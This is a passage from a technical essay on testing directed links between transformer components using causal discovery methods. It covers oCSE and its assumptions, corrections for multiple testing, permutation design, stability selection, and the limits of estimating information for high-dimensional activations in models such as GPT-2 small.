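The second stage removes components that were selected early because they resemble several real sources at once. Suppose the target is $Y = A + B + e$, and a third component $C$ outputs $A + B$ plus noise of variance 0.5 but has no effect on the target. On its own, $C$ provides 0.381 nats of information about $Y$, compared with 0.203 each for $A$ and $B$, so the procedure selects $C$ first. $A$ then adds 0.024 nats and $B$ another 0.144. Given both $A$ and $B$, $C$ adds nothing, so backward removal drops it.

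Sun and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, the components that directly affect a target (its causal parents) are the smallest set with the largest possible causation entropy. They stated the assumptions for a system that develops in time:

- *Temporal Markov property.* The next state depends only on the current state, by a rule that does not change.
- *Spatial Markov property.* Given the current state of a target's parents, no other component helps to predict the target.
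- *Faithfulness.* Each parent makes a detectable difference to the prediction, whatever other components are already in the set.

Forward selection continues until the set contains every parent, because faithfulness guarantees that any missing parent would add information. Backward removal then deletes every component that is not a parent, because the spatial Markov property guarantees that these components add none once all the parents are in the set.

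For a target with ten parents among 1,024 candidates, an exhaustive search would have to evaluate more than $10^{23}$ possible sets of ten, while forward selection needs about 11,000 evaluations if it picks only parents. Forward selection also keeps the conditioning sets small, which reduces the number of observations needed.

Sun and colleagues tested oCSE on simulated linear Gaussian networks with random links and about ten inputs per node. With 200 observations, conditioning on all other nodes worked for small networks but failed as the number of nodes approached 200, while oCSE kept both kinds of error close to zero. With 200 nodes and 2,000 observations, pairwise transfer entropy produced more false links as disturbances took longer to die out, while oCSE produced almost none. About 300 observations were enough for networks of up to 500 nodes, and the number needed rose in proportion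 to the number of inputs per node. These results came from forward selection alone, because backward removal made almost no difference on these networks.

A trained transformer is a less favourable case. A head in layer 20 of the 32-layer model can respond to 608 earlier heads and 19 MLPs. If most of them matter a little, the head has many parents, and conditioning only on those parents has little advantage over conditioning on everything.

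### Which assumptions do activations violate?

The temporal assumption fails along depth. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and a head in layer 9 can depend directly on one in layer 2. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares a transformer to a program in which each line sets a value once and can use all the values set before it. This violation is the least serious, because a researcher with independent prompts can treat every earlier component as a candidate and each prompt as one draw, and the justification for the procedure then needs only the other two assumptions. The violation matters more for token series, because attention can reach back to the start of the text. Sun and colleagues handle longer memory by adding delayed copies of each component as candidates, which works only if the memory has a fixed limit.

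The spatial assumption requires recording all the parents. A study that records only attention heads omits the embeddings and the MLPs, which are common causes of many heads. Two heads that respond to the same unrecorded MLP will look connected, and neither stage of oCSE can remove the link.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists exclusive-or relations, cancelling paths and deterministic relations as ways faithfulness can fail, and proposes a weaker condition. In the exclusive-or example, every candidate's causation entropy is initially zero, so forward selection stops with an empty set. Sun and colleagues acknowledged this case but considered it rare because it requires exactly equal probabilities. If each input is 1 on 60% of occasions, either one alone provides 0.028 bits. With enough data, forward selection will find one of them, and the other then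 provides 0.97 bits. Cancelling paths may be harder to dismiss as coincidence, since training could favour a component that erases another's output.

Deterministic relations are a more general problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain from $X$ to $Y$ to $Z$ in which $Y$ is an exact function of $X$. Given $X$, $Y$ adds no information about $Z$, so a standard algorithm deletes the true link from $Y$ to $Z$. In a transformer processing a fixed text, the embeddings determine every later activation. If the embeddings are among the candidates, the procedure may select them and discard the heads that carry the information to the target.

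*Factored space models* (2024) gives an example that closely resembles the residual stream. One variable is the average of several others, and a later variable depends on the average plus noise. Once either the average or the individual values are known, the other adds no information about the later variable. No causal graph has exactly this pattern of independences. A head that reads a sum of earlier outputs produces the same ambiguity if the candidates include both the sum and its terms.

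The theorem also fails to identify duplicate sources as parents. It defines the parents as the components that belong to every set with the maximum causation entropy. With two identical heads, one such set contains only the first head and another contains only the second, so neither belongs to every such set. The procedure returns whichever head it picks first. Some of these faithfulness violations may occur only within a component. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that the coordinates of a vector can be near-duplicates while faithfulness still holds between whole vectors, which is a reason to test a head's output as a unit.

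### Software

*CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) presents version 1.1 of a Python package that implements oCSE. The package runs the forward and backward stages and offers several estimators, including Gaussian, nearest-neighbour and kernel-density estimators and one for count data. It outputs a network in which each link has a lag, a conditional mutual information and a p-value. Earlier implementations were mostly research prototypes.

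Slote and colleagues report 354 unit tests that cover all of the code. They generated and verified the tests with the help of language models and checked them one by one. Such tests can confirm that the functions compute what their programmers intended, but not that the inferred links are right. For the accuracy of the links, they give one example, a simulated linear Gaussian system with five nodes and 1,000 time steps, in which the package recovered the correct network. This system meets the assumptions of the theorem and is far smaller than a transformer.

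CausationEntropy's *Statistical Foundations* lists further conditions for the procedure to find the right set as data accumulate. The parents must be few relative to the number of observations, and their true conditional mutual information must not be vanishingly small. For more than 20 dimensions, the documentation recommends at least 500 observations with the Gaussian estimator and at least 1,000 with the nearest-neighbour estimator.

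The package takes a time series as input and tests for lagged links. If each row held the activations for one independent prompt, it would compare the sources on one prompt with the target on the next and find no links. Moving the target's column down one row before the analysis solves this, because a lag of one then pairs each target activation with the source activations from the same prompt.

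## How is significance judged when thousands of pairs are tested?

A p-value below 0.05 is weak evidence of a link when it is one of thousands. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's language model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. There are 66 ways to pick two different layers, and each gives 144 pairs of heads, so 9,504 pairs have the source in an earlier layer than the target. If no links existed, about 475 of these pairs would still be significant at the 5% level. The two neurons in the F-statistic example had a p-value of 0.0005, which is convincing for one pair chosen in advance, but about five of 9,504 unlinked pairs would have a p-value that low by chance.

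### Corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small, the threshold becomes 0.05/9,504, or 5.3 in a million. This keeps the family-wise error rate (the probability of even one false positive) at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. With 400 prompts, a source must remove about 5% of the target's squared error to count as a link, compared with 1% in a single test.

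Such a low threshold is expensive to reach by shuffling. A permutation test recomputes the statistic on $B$ shuffled copies of the data, in which the source adds nothing. If $b$ of the copies give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value, in the form that CausationEntropy's documentation uses, is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

A p-value computed from $B$ shuffles can never be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so each pair needs about 190,000 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold, or 1.8 billion for all pairs. The package that Slote and colleagues describe runs 200 shuffles per pair by default, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.005 and no pair could pass the threshold. The F-statistic doesn't need shuffles because its null distribution is known from theory, but most nonlinear estimators have no such theory.

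Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict criterion in 1995, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the links declared significant. Their procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ links. Suppose ten tests give the six p-values below and four others above 0.2.

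| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

The fifth-smallest p-value is the largest one below its Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off, so the procedure accepts the first five links, even though the fourth p-value is above its own cut-off. Bonferroni would accept only the first link, and an uncorrected test would accept six.

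The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Tests on pairs of heads are not independent, since every head in GPT-2 small belongs to 132 pairs. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing the cut-offs by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ makes the guarantee hold under any dependence. For the ten tests in the example, that sum is 2.9, and only one link remains significant. For 9,504 tests it is 9.7, so a researcher who wants a 5% rate has to run the ordinary procedure at about 0.5%.

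The false discovery rate is the more useful criterion for a filter that selects pairs for intervention, because a false positive wastes only one ablation. It also needs fewer shuffles if there are many links. With 200 shuffles, however, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can accept links in GPT-2 small only if at least 946 pairs tie at the smallest possible p-value. If a fixed rule then picks the top ten from the tied pairs, two analyses can look more alike than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared the important heads in two versions of a transformer. The two sets overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke the ties, but much less when ties were broken at random.

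The maximum-statistic method controls the family-wise error rate with far fewer shuffles. For each shuffle, the researcher computes the statistic for every pair and keeps only the largest value. A real pair passes at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. A thousand shuffles are enough, because each maximum is already the most extreme of 9,504 values. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019) show in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* that for $n$ independent candidates the method is equivalent to testing each one at the level

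$$1-(1-0.05)^{1/n}$$

which for 9,504 pairs is 5.4 in a million, barely above Bonferroni. The method gains more when sources resemble each other, provided that each shuffle reorders the prompts in the same way for every source. Twelve identical heads then count as one candidate. The statistics must also be on a common scale, since otherwise the pairs with the most dimensions will supply nearly all the maxima.

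### What should a shuffle preserve?

A shuffle must make the null hypothesis true and leave everything else unchanged. In a conditional test, the null hypothesis is that the source adds no information about the target once the conditioning set is known. The source may still depend on the conditioning set, however strongly. Shuffling the source freely across prompts destroys that dependence too, so the test compares the real data with data in which the source is unrelated to both the target and the conditioning set.

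The error can be large. In the earlier binning example, coarse bins gave a false transfer entropy of 0.014 bits between a source and a target that were related only through the history. With 1,000 observations, only 5% of free shuffles give a transfer entropy above 0.004 bits, so the false link looks highly significant.

The remedy is to exchange source values only between observations with similar conditioning values. If the conditioning variable is whether a prompt contains computer code, the researcher shuffles source values separately within the prompts that contain code and those that don't. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is valid because the null hypothesis makes source and target independent within a group that shares the same conditioning value, so every order of the source values is equally likely. In the binning example, exchanging values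 only between observations with nearly equal histories preserves the source's correlation with the history. The shuffled data then give about 0.015 bits on average, as the real data do, so the test no longer finds a false link.

Continuous conditioning values rarely repeat. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, therefore gave each observation the source value of one of its nearest neighbours, measured by the conditioning values, and avoided using any source value twice where possible. He found that five to ten neighbours usually reproduced the true null distribution well. Unrestricted shuffling made the null values too low, which led to false positives. Each observation counts as its own first neighbour, so with only one to three neighbours the shuffled data stayed so close to the original that the test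 lost power.

Runge tested the method on 50 to 2,000 observations and up to ten conditioning variables. It kept false positives near the intended 5% in most cases, but the rate was 7% to 11% in one test with discrete variables, so it may also be too high for neurons that are often exactly zero. If the source varies rapidly with the conditioning variable, even five neighbours can be too many. More generally, *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves that no valid test can have much power when close matches in the conditioning set are rare, and they become rarer as conditioning components are added.

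*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* notes that nearest-neighbour tests still depend on local permutation and require heavy computation. CausationEntropy's documentation lists an alternative that needs less computation. The researcher predicts the source from the conditioning set, shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions. This preserves the predicted part of the relation, but it fails if the size of the errors depends on the conditioning set, for instance if they are larger on code.

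### Tokens of one prompt are not independent

Most tests assume independent observations, and tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a language and much of their context. Suppose a researcher records 100 tokens from each of 400 prompts. Within a prompt, the source's values at any two tokens have a correlation of 0.5, and the target's prediction errors have a correlation of 0.2. If the source has no effect, the variance of its estimated coefficient is larger than the standard formula assumes by a factor of

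$$1 + (100-1)\times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 10.9$$

The 40,000 rows therefore contain about as much information as 3,700 independent ones. A test at the nominal 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time. Corrections for multiple testing do not help, because they assume that each p-value is correct.

Shuffling individual tokens gives the same kind of error, because it breaks the dependence between tokens in a series. Whole prompts should be shuffled instead. Neuroscientists face the same choice with repeated trials of an experiment, and Novelli and colleagues shuffle the order of the source's trials while keeping each trial intact. For a language model, this means pairing the source's complete series from one prompt with the target's series from another, with token positions aligned. Prompts built from the same template may need to move together.

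Exchanging whole prompts still breaks the dependence between the source and the conditioning set, and finding two prompts with similar conditioning values at every token is much harder than matching single observations. In a regression, it is easier to compute standard errors clustered by prompt, or to resample whole prompts with replacement and recompute the gain each time. The simplest solution is to use one token per prompt, as in the F-statistic example.

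A single long series has no other trials to exchange, so CausationEntropy's documentation suggests shuffling blocks of consecutive steps. For the nearest-neighbour estimator, Novelli and colleagues also exclude observations close in time from the neighbour search, because their closeness in time alone makes them similar. They checked this on brain scans by combining ten regions from different people, so that no region could influence another, and false positives occurred at about the intended rate. Researchers can run a similar check on a language model by taking the source's activations from one set of prompts and the target's from an unrelated set.

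### Testing targets before links

Novelli and colleagues reduce the number of corrections by organising the tests around targets. For each target, they select sources step by step, much as optimal causation entropy does, using the maximum statistic to decide whether to add the best remaining candidate. They prune the set with a corresponding minimum statistic, then use an omnibus test to check whether all the selected sources together provide significant information about the target. This gives one p-value per target, and they apply a false discovery rate correction to these p-values across the whole network. In GPT-2 small, that final correction would cover 132 heads, since the 12 in the first layer have no heads below them.

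The disadvantage is that whether a link is accepted depends on the target's other links. The procedure can discard a fairly strong link because the total information entering its target is not significant, yet keep a weaker link into another target. Novelli and colleagues expect the difference to matter mainly in networks where each node has many inputs of similar strength, and a transformer could well be such a network.

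They tested the procedure on simulated random networks, one set linear and the other chaotic, with 10 to 100 nodes, an average of three inputs per node, and 100 to 10,000 time steps. The significance level was 0.001 per target, with 1,000 shuffles. With 10,000 steps, precision (the share of reported links that were real) and recall (the share of real links found) both exceeded 98% on average. With 100 or 1,000 steps, precision remained that high but recall fell, especially in larger networks. In networks without any links, the share of targets that received a false source matched the chosen significance level.

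Whether to relax the significance level depended on the amount of data. With 100 steps, going from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered precision by more than five times as much as it raised recall. With 1,000 steps, the gain in recall was more than five times the loss in precision. Computing time is another constraint. For 100 nodes, 10,000 steps and only 200 shuffles, the nearest-neighbour version took up to 335 hours per target on one processor core, or 6.7 hours on a graphics processor. In these simulations, every node was recorded, each had independent noise, and there were few links, so the error rates are a best case for neural network activations.

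### Stability selection

Another approach asks whether a link reappears when the data change. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection procedure on many random halves of the data and keep the candidates that it selects in at least a share $\pi$ of them. About 100 halves are enough in practice. If the procedure selects $q$ of $p$ candidates on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

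$$\mathrm{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 132 candidate sources. If the procedure picks ten of them per half and $\pi$ is 0.9, the bound on the expected number of false sources is $100/(0.8\times132) = 0.95$. Across all 9,504 pairs, the procedure can select about 87 pairs per half while keeping the expected number of false links at one or fewer.

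The stability selection theorem bounds the expected number of false selections, although CausationEntropy's documentation presents the method as controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selections that are false. If the head has no real sources, every selection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of selecting anything. A bound of 0.95 on the expected number of false selections allows that probability to be as high as 95%.

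The theorem requires independent observations, so the halves must consist of whole prompts. It also assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing and that all the irrelevant candidates are exchangeable, and so equally likely to be selected. Heads violate the last assumption because irrelevant heads that resemble a real source are selected more often than others. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, although the bound was quite reliable in its experiments with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also found that the bound worked well on real data.

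Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumptions about exchangeability and guessing by drawing the halves in pairs that do not overlap. Their bound limits how many rarely selected candidates the method keeps. With 1,000 candidates, 50 selections per half and $\pi = 0.6$, the average selection probability is 5%, and the method keeps on average at most a quarter as many candidates below that level as a single half would select. The bound does not cover irrelevant candidates that the original procedure selects often. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) replies that a variable selected so often is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for prediction, but in a diagram of influences, a head is a false link if it merely resembles a real source or shares an unrecorded cause with the target, and such heads can be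 selected in every half. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) extends Shah and Samworth's bound to a method meant to exclude irrelevant variables that correlate with real ones, again for independent observations.

### Is any null hypothesis exactly true?

Every correction described so far assumes that many pairs have no link. In a transformer, no practical conditioning set fully accounts for what two heads have in common, so the dependence between them may be tiny but is rarely exactly zero. With enough prompts, a test will produce formally correct rejections of almost every null hypothesis.

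Stricter corrections only increase the number of prompts at which this happens. Moving from a single test at 5% to the Bonferroni threshold for GPT-2 small raises the required F-statistic from 3.8 to about 21 in large samples. Since $F$ grows in proportion to the number of prompts, using 5.4 times as many prompts offsets the correction.

One response is to report the size of each gain with a confidence interval and rank the pairs by size. More prompts then narrow the intervals instead of adding apparent links. A researcher who needs a yes-or-no answer can instead test the null hypothesis that the gain is no larger than some minimum that matters. In the F-statistic example, the source removed 3% of the squared error on 400 prompts, which gave a p-value of 0.0005 against the null hypothesis of no gain. Against the null hypothesis that the true figure is at most 1%, the p-value is about 0.07,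 so the link is no longer significant. With 4,000 prompts, the same 3% gives a p-value of about one in a million against this second null hypothesis, which would pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

Malinsky (2024) proposes the reverse test in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*. His null hypothesis is that the association exceeds a chosen threshold, and he removes a link only if he can reject that hypothesis. Researchers usually delete a link whenever a test finds no association, even if the test had little chance of detecting one. Malinsky wrote for epidemiologists, who use the resulting graph to estimate causal effects, and a wrongly deleted link can bias those estimates. Running both tests would sort pairs of heads into links above the threshold, negligible links and undecided cases, though choosing the threshold would still require judgement.

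A researcher can set the minimum gain from data by giving the same architecture random weights, running it on the same prompts and computing the same statistics. Gains in this untrained network reflect the shared residual stream and the shared texts, but nothing that training produced. A pair in the trained network would then count only if its gain exceeded, say, 99% of those in several untrained copies. This test identifies links that are stronger than the architecture alone would produce. It doesn't determine whether a link exists at all, because heads in an untrained network also influence one another. The test can also miss real links. Untrained heads usually spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so their outputs may resemble each other more than those of trained heads do, which would set the minimum too high.

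## What happens when activations have hundreds of dimensions?

An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs a vector of 64 numbers, and the model's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each extra dimension adds coefficients to a regression and spreads the data more thinly for a nonlinear estimate, so a set of prompts that is large enough for testing two neurons can have far too few for testing two heads.

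### Gains that arise by chance

Suppose a researcher has 500 independent prompts and predicts one coordinate of a target head from a 64-dimensional history. With the intercept, the restricted regression has 65 coefficients, which leaves 435 degrees of freedom. Each useless predictor removes one of these on average. Adding a 64-dimensional source that has nothing to do with the target therefore lowers the squared error by

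$$\frac{64}{435} = 14.7\%$$

The source neuron in the F-statistic example removed only 3%, and that link was highly significant.

The F-test accounts for the gain expected by chance, but it loses power. The source must reduce the true error variance by about 8% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, compared with 1.6% for a single neuron.

The chi-squared test for vector targets does much worse. If the target also has 64 coordinates, the restricted regression omits $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ coefficients, and the large-sample theory predicts an average log ratio of $4{,}096/500 = 8.2$ for a useless source. The true average for Gaussian data is 11.1. The test statistic is 500 times the log ratio, so its average is 16 standard deviations above the chi-squared mean, and the test would declare practically every unrelated pair of heads significant. Bartlett's correction,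 which here multiplies the log ratio by 370.5 instead of 500, removes nearly all of this error.

If the history is the 768-dimensional residual stream entering the source's layer, the full regression has $768 + 64 + 1 = 833$ coefficients per target coordinate. With 833 prompts or fewer, it can fit every target value exactly, which leaves no error to test. Comparing determinants for all 64 target coordinates requires at least 897 prompts, because with fewer the error covariance matrix has a determinant of zero. A useless source removes 28% of the error by chance with 1,000 prompts and 0.7% with 10,000.

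Using more prompts is therefore the simplest remedy, and it usually takes little compute. It stops working when the question concerns a few hundred hand-written prompts, or when the residual stream has many thousands of dimensions.

### Penalties, held-out error and selection

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients, which makes it possible to fit more coefficients than there are prompts. The test statistic no longer follows an F-distribution, so a researcher has to find the null distribution by shuffling. A more serious problem is that the penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the conditioning set, so the regression does not fully control for it. Suppose the source and the target each equal the history plus independent noise, where the history and both noise terms have variance 1. The source then adds no information about the target beyond the history. If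 the penalty halves the history's coefficient in the restricted regression, the error variance is 1.25. With the same penalty, the full regression attributes part of the history's effect to the source, and the error variance is 1.20. The source therefore appears to reduce the error variance by 4%. Adding prompts does not correct this if the penalty grows in proportion to their number.

Cross-validation fits both regressions on some of the prompts and compares their errors on the rest. This removes the chance gain but introduces a loss, because useless coefficients add noise to predictions on new prompts. With 400 of the 500 prompts used for fitting and Gaussian predictors, a useless 64-dimensional source raises the held-out error by about 24%. A source that truly removed 15% of the error variance would therefore still appear to make predictions worse. A held-out gain is fairly convincing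 evidence of a link if the conditioning set is adequate, but a held-out loss is weak evidence against one. Combining cross-validation with ridge reduces the loss but brings back the problem of incomplete control.

An ordinary Granger test is unreliable if the lasso has chosen its conditioning variables. The lasso sets many coefficients to zero, and Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2019) explain in *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs* that it can drop a variable with a small effect on the target, so that the test wrongly attributes this effect to the source. For example, a conditioning variable might have a coefficient of 0.1 on the target and a correlation of 0.9 with the source, which itself has no effect. With 400 prompts and noise of variance 1, the lasso will often drop the variable. A test without it finds a false link about 44% of the time.

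Hecq and colleagues adapt a procedure called post-double-selection, which Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors developed for estimating treatment effects:

1. Run a lasso of the target on the conditioning variables, leaving the source out.
2. Run a lasso of each source coordinate on the same conditioning variables.
3. Keep every variable that either step selected, add the source, and test it with ordinary least squares.

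A missing variable biases the test only if it is related to both the source and the target. In the example, step 1 may miss the variable, but step 2 will find it because of the 0.9 correlation. Hecq and colleagues describe this as allowing the lasso "one free mistake".

The simulations covered systems of 10 to 100 series with 50 to 500 observations. In a sparse system of 100 series with 100 observations, the recommended version of the test gave 4.9% false positives at the 5% level and detected a real coefficient of 0.2 in 52% of runs. With 500 observations, it detected the coefficient in every run. Its false positive rate also stayed fairly close to 5% in a system that was not sparse, whereas the rate for a test that included only the source and the target reached 45%.

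Two of the method's conditions are hard to meet with activations. The first is sparsity, the assumption that only a few conditioning variables matter, which Hecq and colleagues call the most restrictive. Sparsity is plausible for stock prices, but an attention head reads a projection of the whole residual stream, so most of the 768 coordinates may matter a little. The second is that the number of tested coefficients stays fixed as the data grow. Testing one 64-dimensional head against another involves 4,096 coefficients. For large blocks, Hecq and colleagues suggest a different statistic, based on the largest coefficient, whose critical values must be simulated.

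### How much information can a sample demonstrate?

Nonlinear estimates run into a limit of another kind. If two heads have 64 independent pairs of coordinates and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, the heads share $64 \times 0.83 = 53$ nats. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, showed that nearest-neighbour estimators need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true value. The reason lies in the counts. An observation has at least $k$ neighbours within the chosen distance in each variable, so the KSG estimate for two variables can never exceed

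$$\psi(n) - \psi(k) - \frac1k$$

With 10,000 samples and $k=3$, the ceiling is 8.0 nats, and treating each head as one vector-valued variable does not raise it much. The assumption that density is nearly constant around each observation fails here because strongly dependent variables lie close to a thin surface. Gao and colleagues correct for this by fitting a rotated box to the neighbours, which works well when the relation is smooth and locally almost linear.

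Detecting dependence is easier than measuring it. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger found in *Estimating Mutual Information* that their estimate was zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuations, in every dimension they tried. Conditioning is harder because it requires prompts with similar conditioning values. Among 10,000 prompts with 64 independent Gaussian coordinates, a typical prompt's nearest neighbour is about 70% as far away as a randomly chosen prompt. The local shuffles described in the previous section would then swap source values between prompts with very different conditioning values.

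No cleverer estimator can escape the limit entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that computes a lower bound from $N$ samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that for $N \ge 50$ such a bound will, with probability at least 96%, be no larger than

$$2\ln N + 5$$

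nats. For 10,000 samples this is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits, less than half of what the two heads share. A stricter version concerns Kullback–Leibler divergence when one of the two distributions is known exactly and the other only through samples. There the limit is $\ln N$, or 9.2 nats.

The proof depends on whether values repeat in a sample. A sample of 10,000 from a list of several hundred million equally likely values will probably contain no repeats, and the same is true of a sample from a list a billion times longer. Since the two samples look alike, a method that must not overestimate the entropy of the shorter list cannot report more than that entropy for either one. This limit is roughly $2\ln N$, where $N$ is the sample size. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples.

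The theorem does not apply to methods that assume something about the distribution. A Gaussian estimate can be 53 nats, and it will be right if the data are Gaussian. McAllester and Stratos suggest subtracting one cross-entropy from another, as NJEE does, because this estimated large values better in their experiments.

TREET, which Luxembourg and colleagues designed for high-dimensional data, estimates transfer entropy by subtracting one divergence from another, so its accuracy depends on the size of both divergences as well as the size of their difference. If the true divergences are 40 and 37 nats, the transfer entropy is only 3 nats. But the lower bounds that 10,000 samples can guarantee would be far below both divergences, and the difference between those bounds could be anything, including zero.

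### What each reduction discards

Most researchers will therefore reduce the dimension of the vectors first. If the conditioning set stays the same, replacing the source or the target with a function of itself cannot increase the conditional mutual information, so it can hide real links but cannot create new ones.

Reducing a vector to its norm, or length, is the most drastic choice, since it keeps one number and discards the direction. Suppose a head writes the vector $v$ when the subject of a sentence is plural and $-v$ when it is singular, and a later head responds to the difference. If both cases are equally common, the first head passes on 1 bit, but the norm of its output is the same on every prompt and can't predict anything. This example is plausible because transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so much of what a later component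 can respond to is direction. The norm measures how strongly a head writes, which is useful only if that strength varies with the information the head passes on.

Principal components are the directions along which a vector varies most, so keeping only the leading ones can discard variation that the target depends on. Suppose a source has two independent coordinates, one with variance 100 that no later part of the network uses, and one with variance 1 that the target copies with noise of variance 1. The first principal component keeps 99% of the variance but none of the 0.35 nats of information that the source provides about the target. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance before the analysis changes which directions lead, but does not ensure that the target depends on them.

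A researcher looking for a particular message can project the vector onto a chosen direction, such as one that separates singular from plural subjects. The projection discards everything at right angles to that direction, so a negative result applies only to that direction. The head may still encode the same distinction along another direction or nonlinearly. The researcher must also choose the direction using separate prompts. If a regression on the original 500 prompts picks the direction in a useless source that best predicts the target, that single predictor will show the same 14.7% chance gain, with an F-statistic of about 75.

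Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than principal components, but an autoencoder typically has many more features than the activation vector has coordinates. It therefore reduces the number of dimensions only if the researcher tests a few features at a time, which leaves out the other features and the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Rare features also score low on any measure averaged over prompts. A binary feature that is on for one prompt in 1,000 has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so its transfer entropy to any target cannot exceed that, even if it determines the target's output whenever it is on. A sample of 10,000 prompts would contain only about ten in which the feature is on.

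Murphy and colleagues learn the reduction instead of fixing it in advance. A network compresses the source's past, with the target's past as an extra input. Training penalizes each bit the network keeps and rewards prediction of the target's future, so the compressed signal shows which parts of the source help predict that future. The method requires training for each link, and the answer may not be unique. In one simulated system, two target processes held the same bit one step apart. The method located the bit in one process in half of the runs and in the other process in the rest.

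### Reducing the conditioning set

Reducing the dimension of the conditioning vector is more dangerous because it can create a false link, as coarse bins for the history did. Suppose two later neurons each respond to the sign of the head that writes $v$ or $-v$, with independent errors on 10% of prompts, like neurons $X$ and $Y$ in the first section. The neurons share 0.32 bits, which conditioning on the head's full output removes. Conditioning only on the output's norm leaves all 0.32 bits, because the norm is constant. Conditioning on principal components also leaves the shared information whenever the common cause lies in the components left out. Transfer entropy between reduced heads has the same risk, because it conditions on the target's past, which is usually reduced in the same way as its present.

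*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) uses a visual version of the problem as a benchmark, in which the conditioning variable is a crop from an image. The full image adds no information about the other variable when the crop contains the whole object, but it does when the crop is shifted and cuts off part of the object. A test that rejects independence for the shifted crop is statistically correct, so neither a stricter threshold nor more prompts will remove the link.

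### Recent tests that keep the whole conditioning vector

The alternative is to condition on every coordinate with a flexible model. The generalised covariance measure, by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters, predicts the source and the target separately from the conditioning set, then tests whether the two prediction errors are correlated. Any regression method will do, including a neural network. As with double selection, a mistake in one regression does little harm if the other is accurate.

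When both regressions miss the same term, their prediction errors become correlated, and the test can mistake this for a link. Suppose each regression leaves out a common term with variance 0.05, and each also has independent noise with variance 1. The prediction errors then have a correlation of 0.048. A test at the 5% level finds this false link in about 18% of samples of 500 prompts and nearly always with 10,000. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces false positives to the same source in a broader family of tests, which use kernels to compare the prediction errors. In two simulated settings with a multi-dimensional conditioning variable, the paper's test wrongly rejected independence in 21% and 10% of cases at a nominal 5% level. The paper stresses that fitting the regressions on separate data does not solve this. The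 regression errors have to shrink as the number of test prompts grows.

Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that any conditional independence test, however flexible, has no power to detect dependence if it keeps its false positive rate for every continuous distribution. In an example from He et al., the source and target both contain the thirtieth decimal digit of the conditioning variable. They are independent given that variable, but an analyst who doesn't know to check that digit will see a strong link. A direction of the residual stream with very little variance could cause a similar problem if later layers amplify it.

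Tests with guarantees in high dimension therefore restrict the distributions they allow. *Testing independence and conditional independence in high dimensions via coordinatewise Gaussianization* (2025) proves that its test based on linear regressions controls false positives even when the number of dimensions grows exponentially with the sample size. The test's power guarantee depends on the largest covariance between the errors of one source coordinate and one target coordinate, so it may not cover a link spread thinly over all 64 coordinates. *Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (2026) extends its results on false positives and power to high-dimensional conditioning vectors, provided the models learn the conditional means accurately enough.

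These results are mostly theoretical so far. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* rates tests based on machine learning as moderate for large conditioning sets and nearest-neighbour tests as weak, but notes that evidence for the machine-learning tests is limited and that none of the seven software libraries it compared includes one. The benchmarks are also easier than the residual stream because they condition on fewer dimensions. In the simulated brain recordings that the adaptive-betting paper uses, the two sets of signals have 100 cells each, but the conditioning variable has only four numbers, two for an animal's head direction and two for its position.

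## Can the tests work on a system that has no noise of its own?

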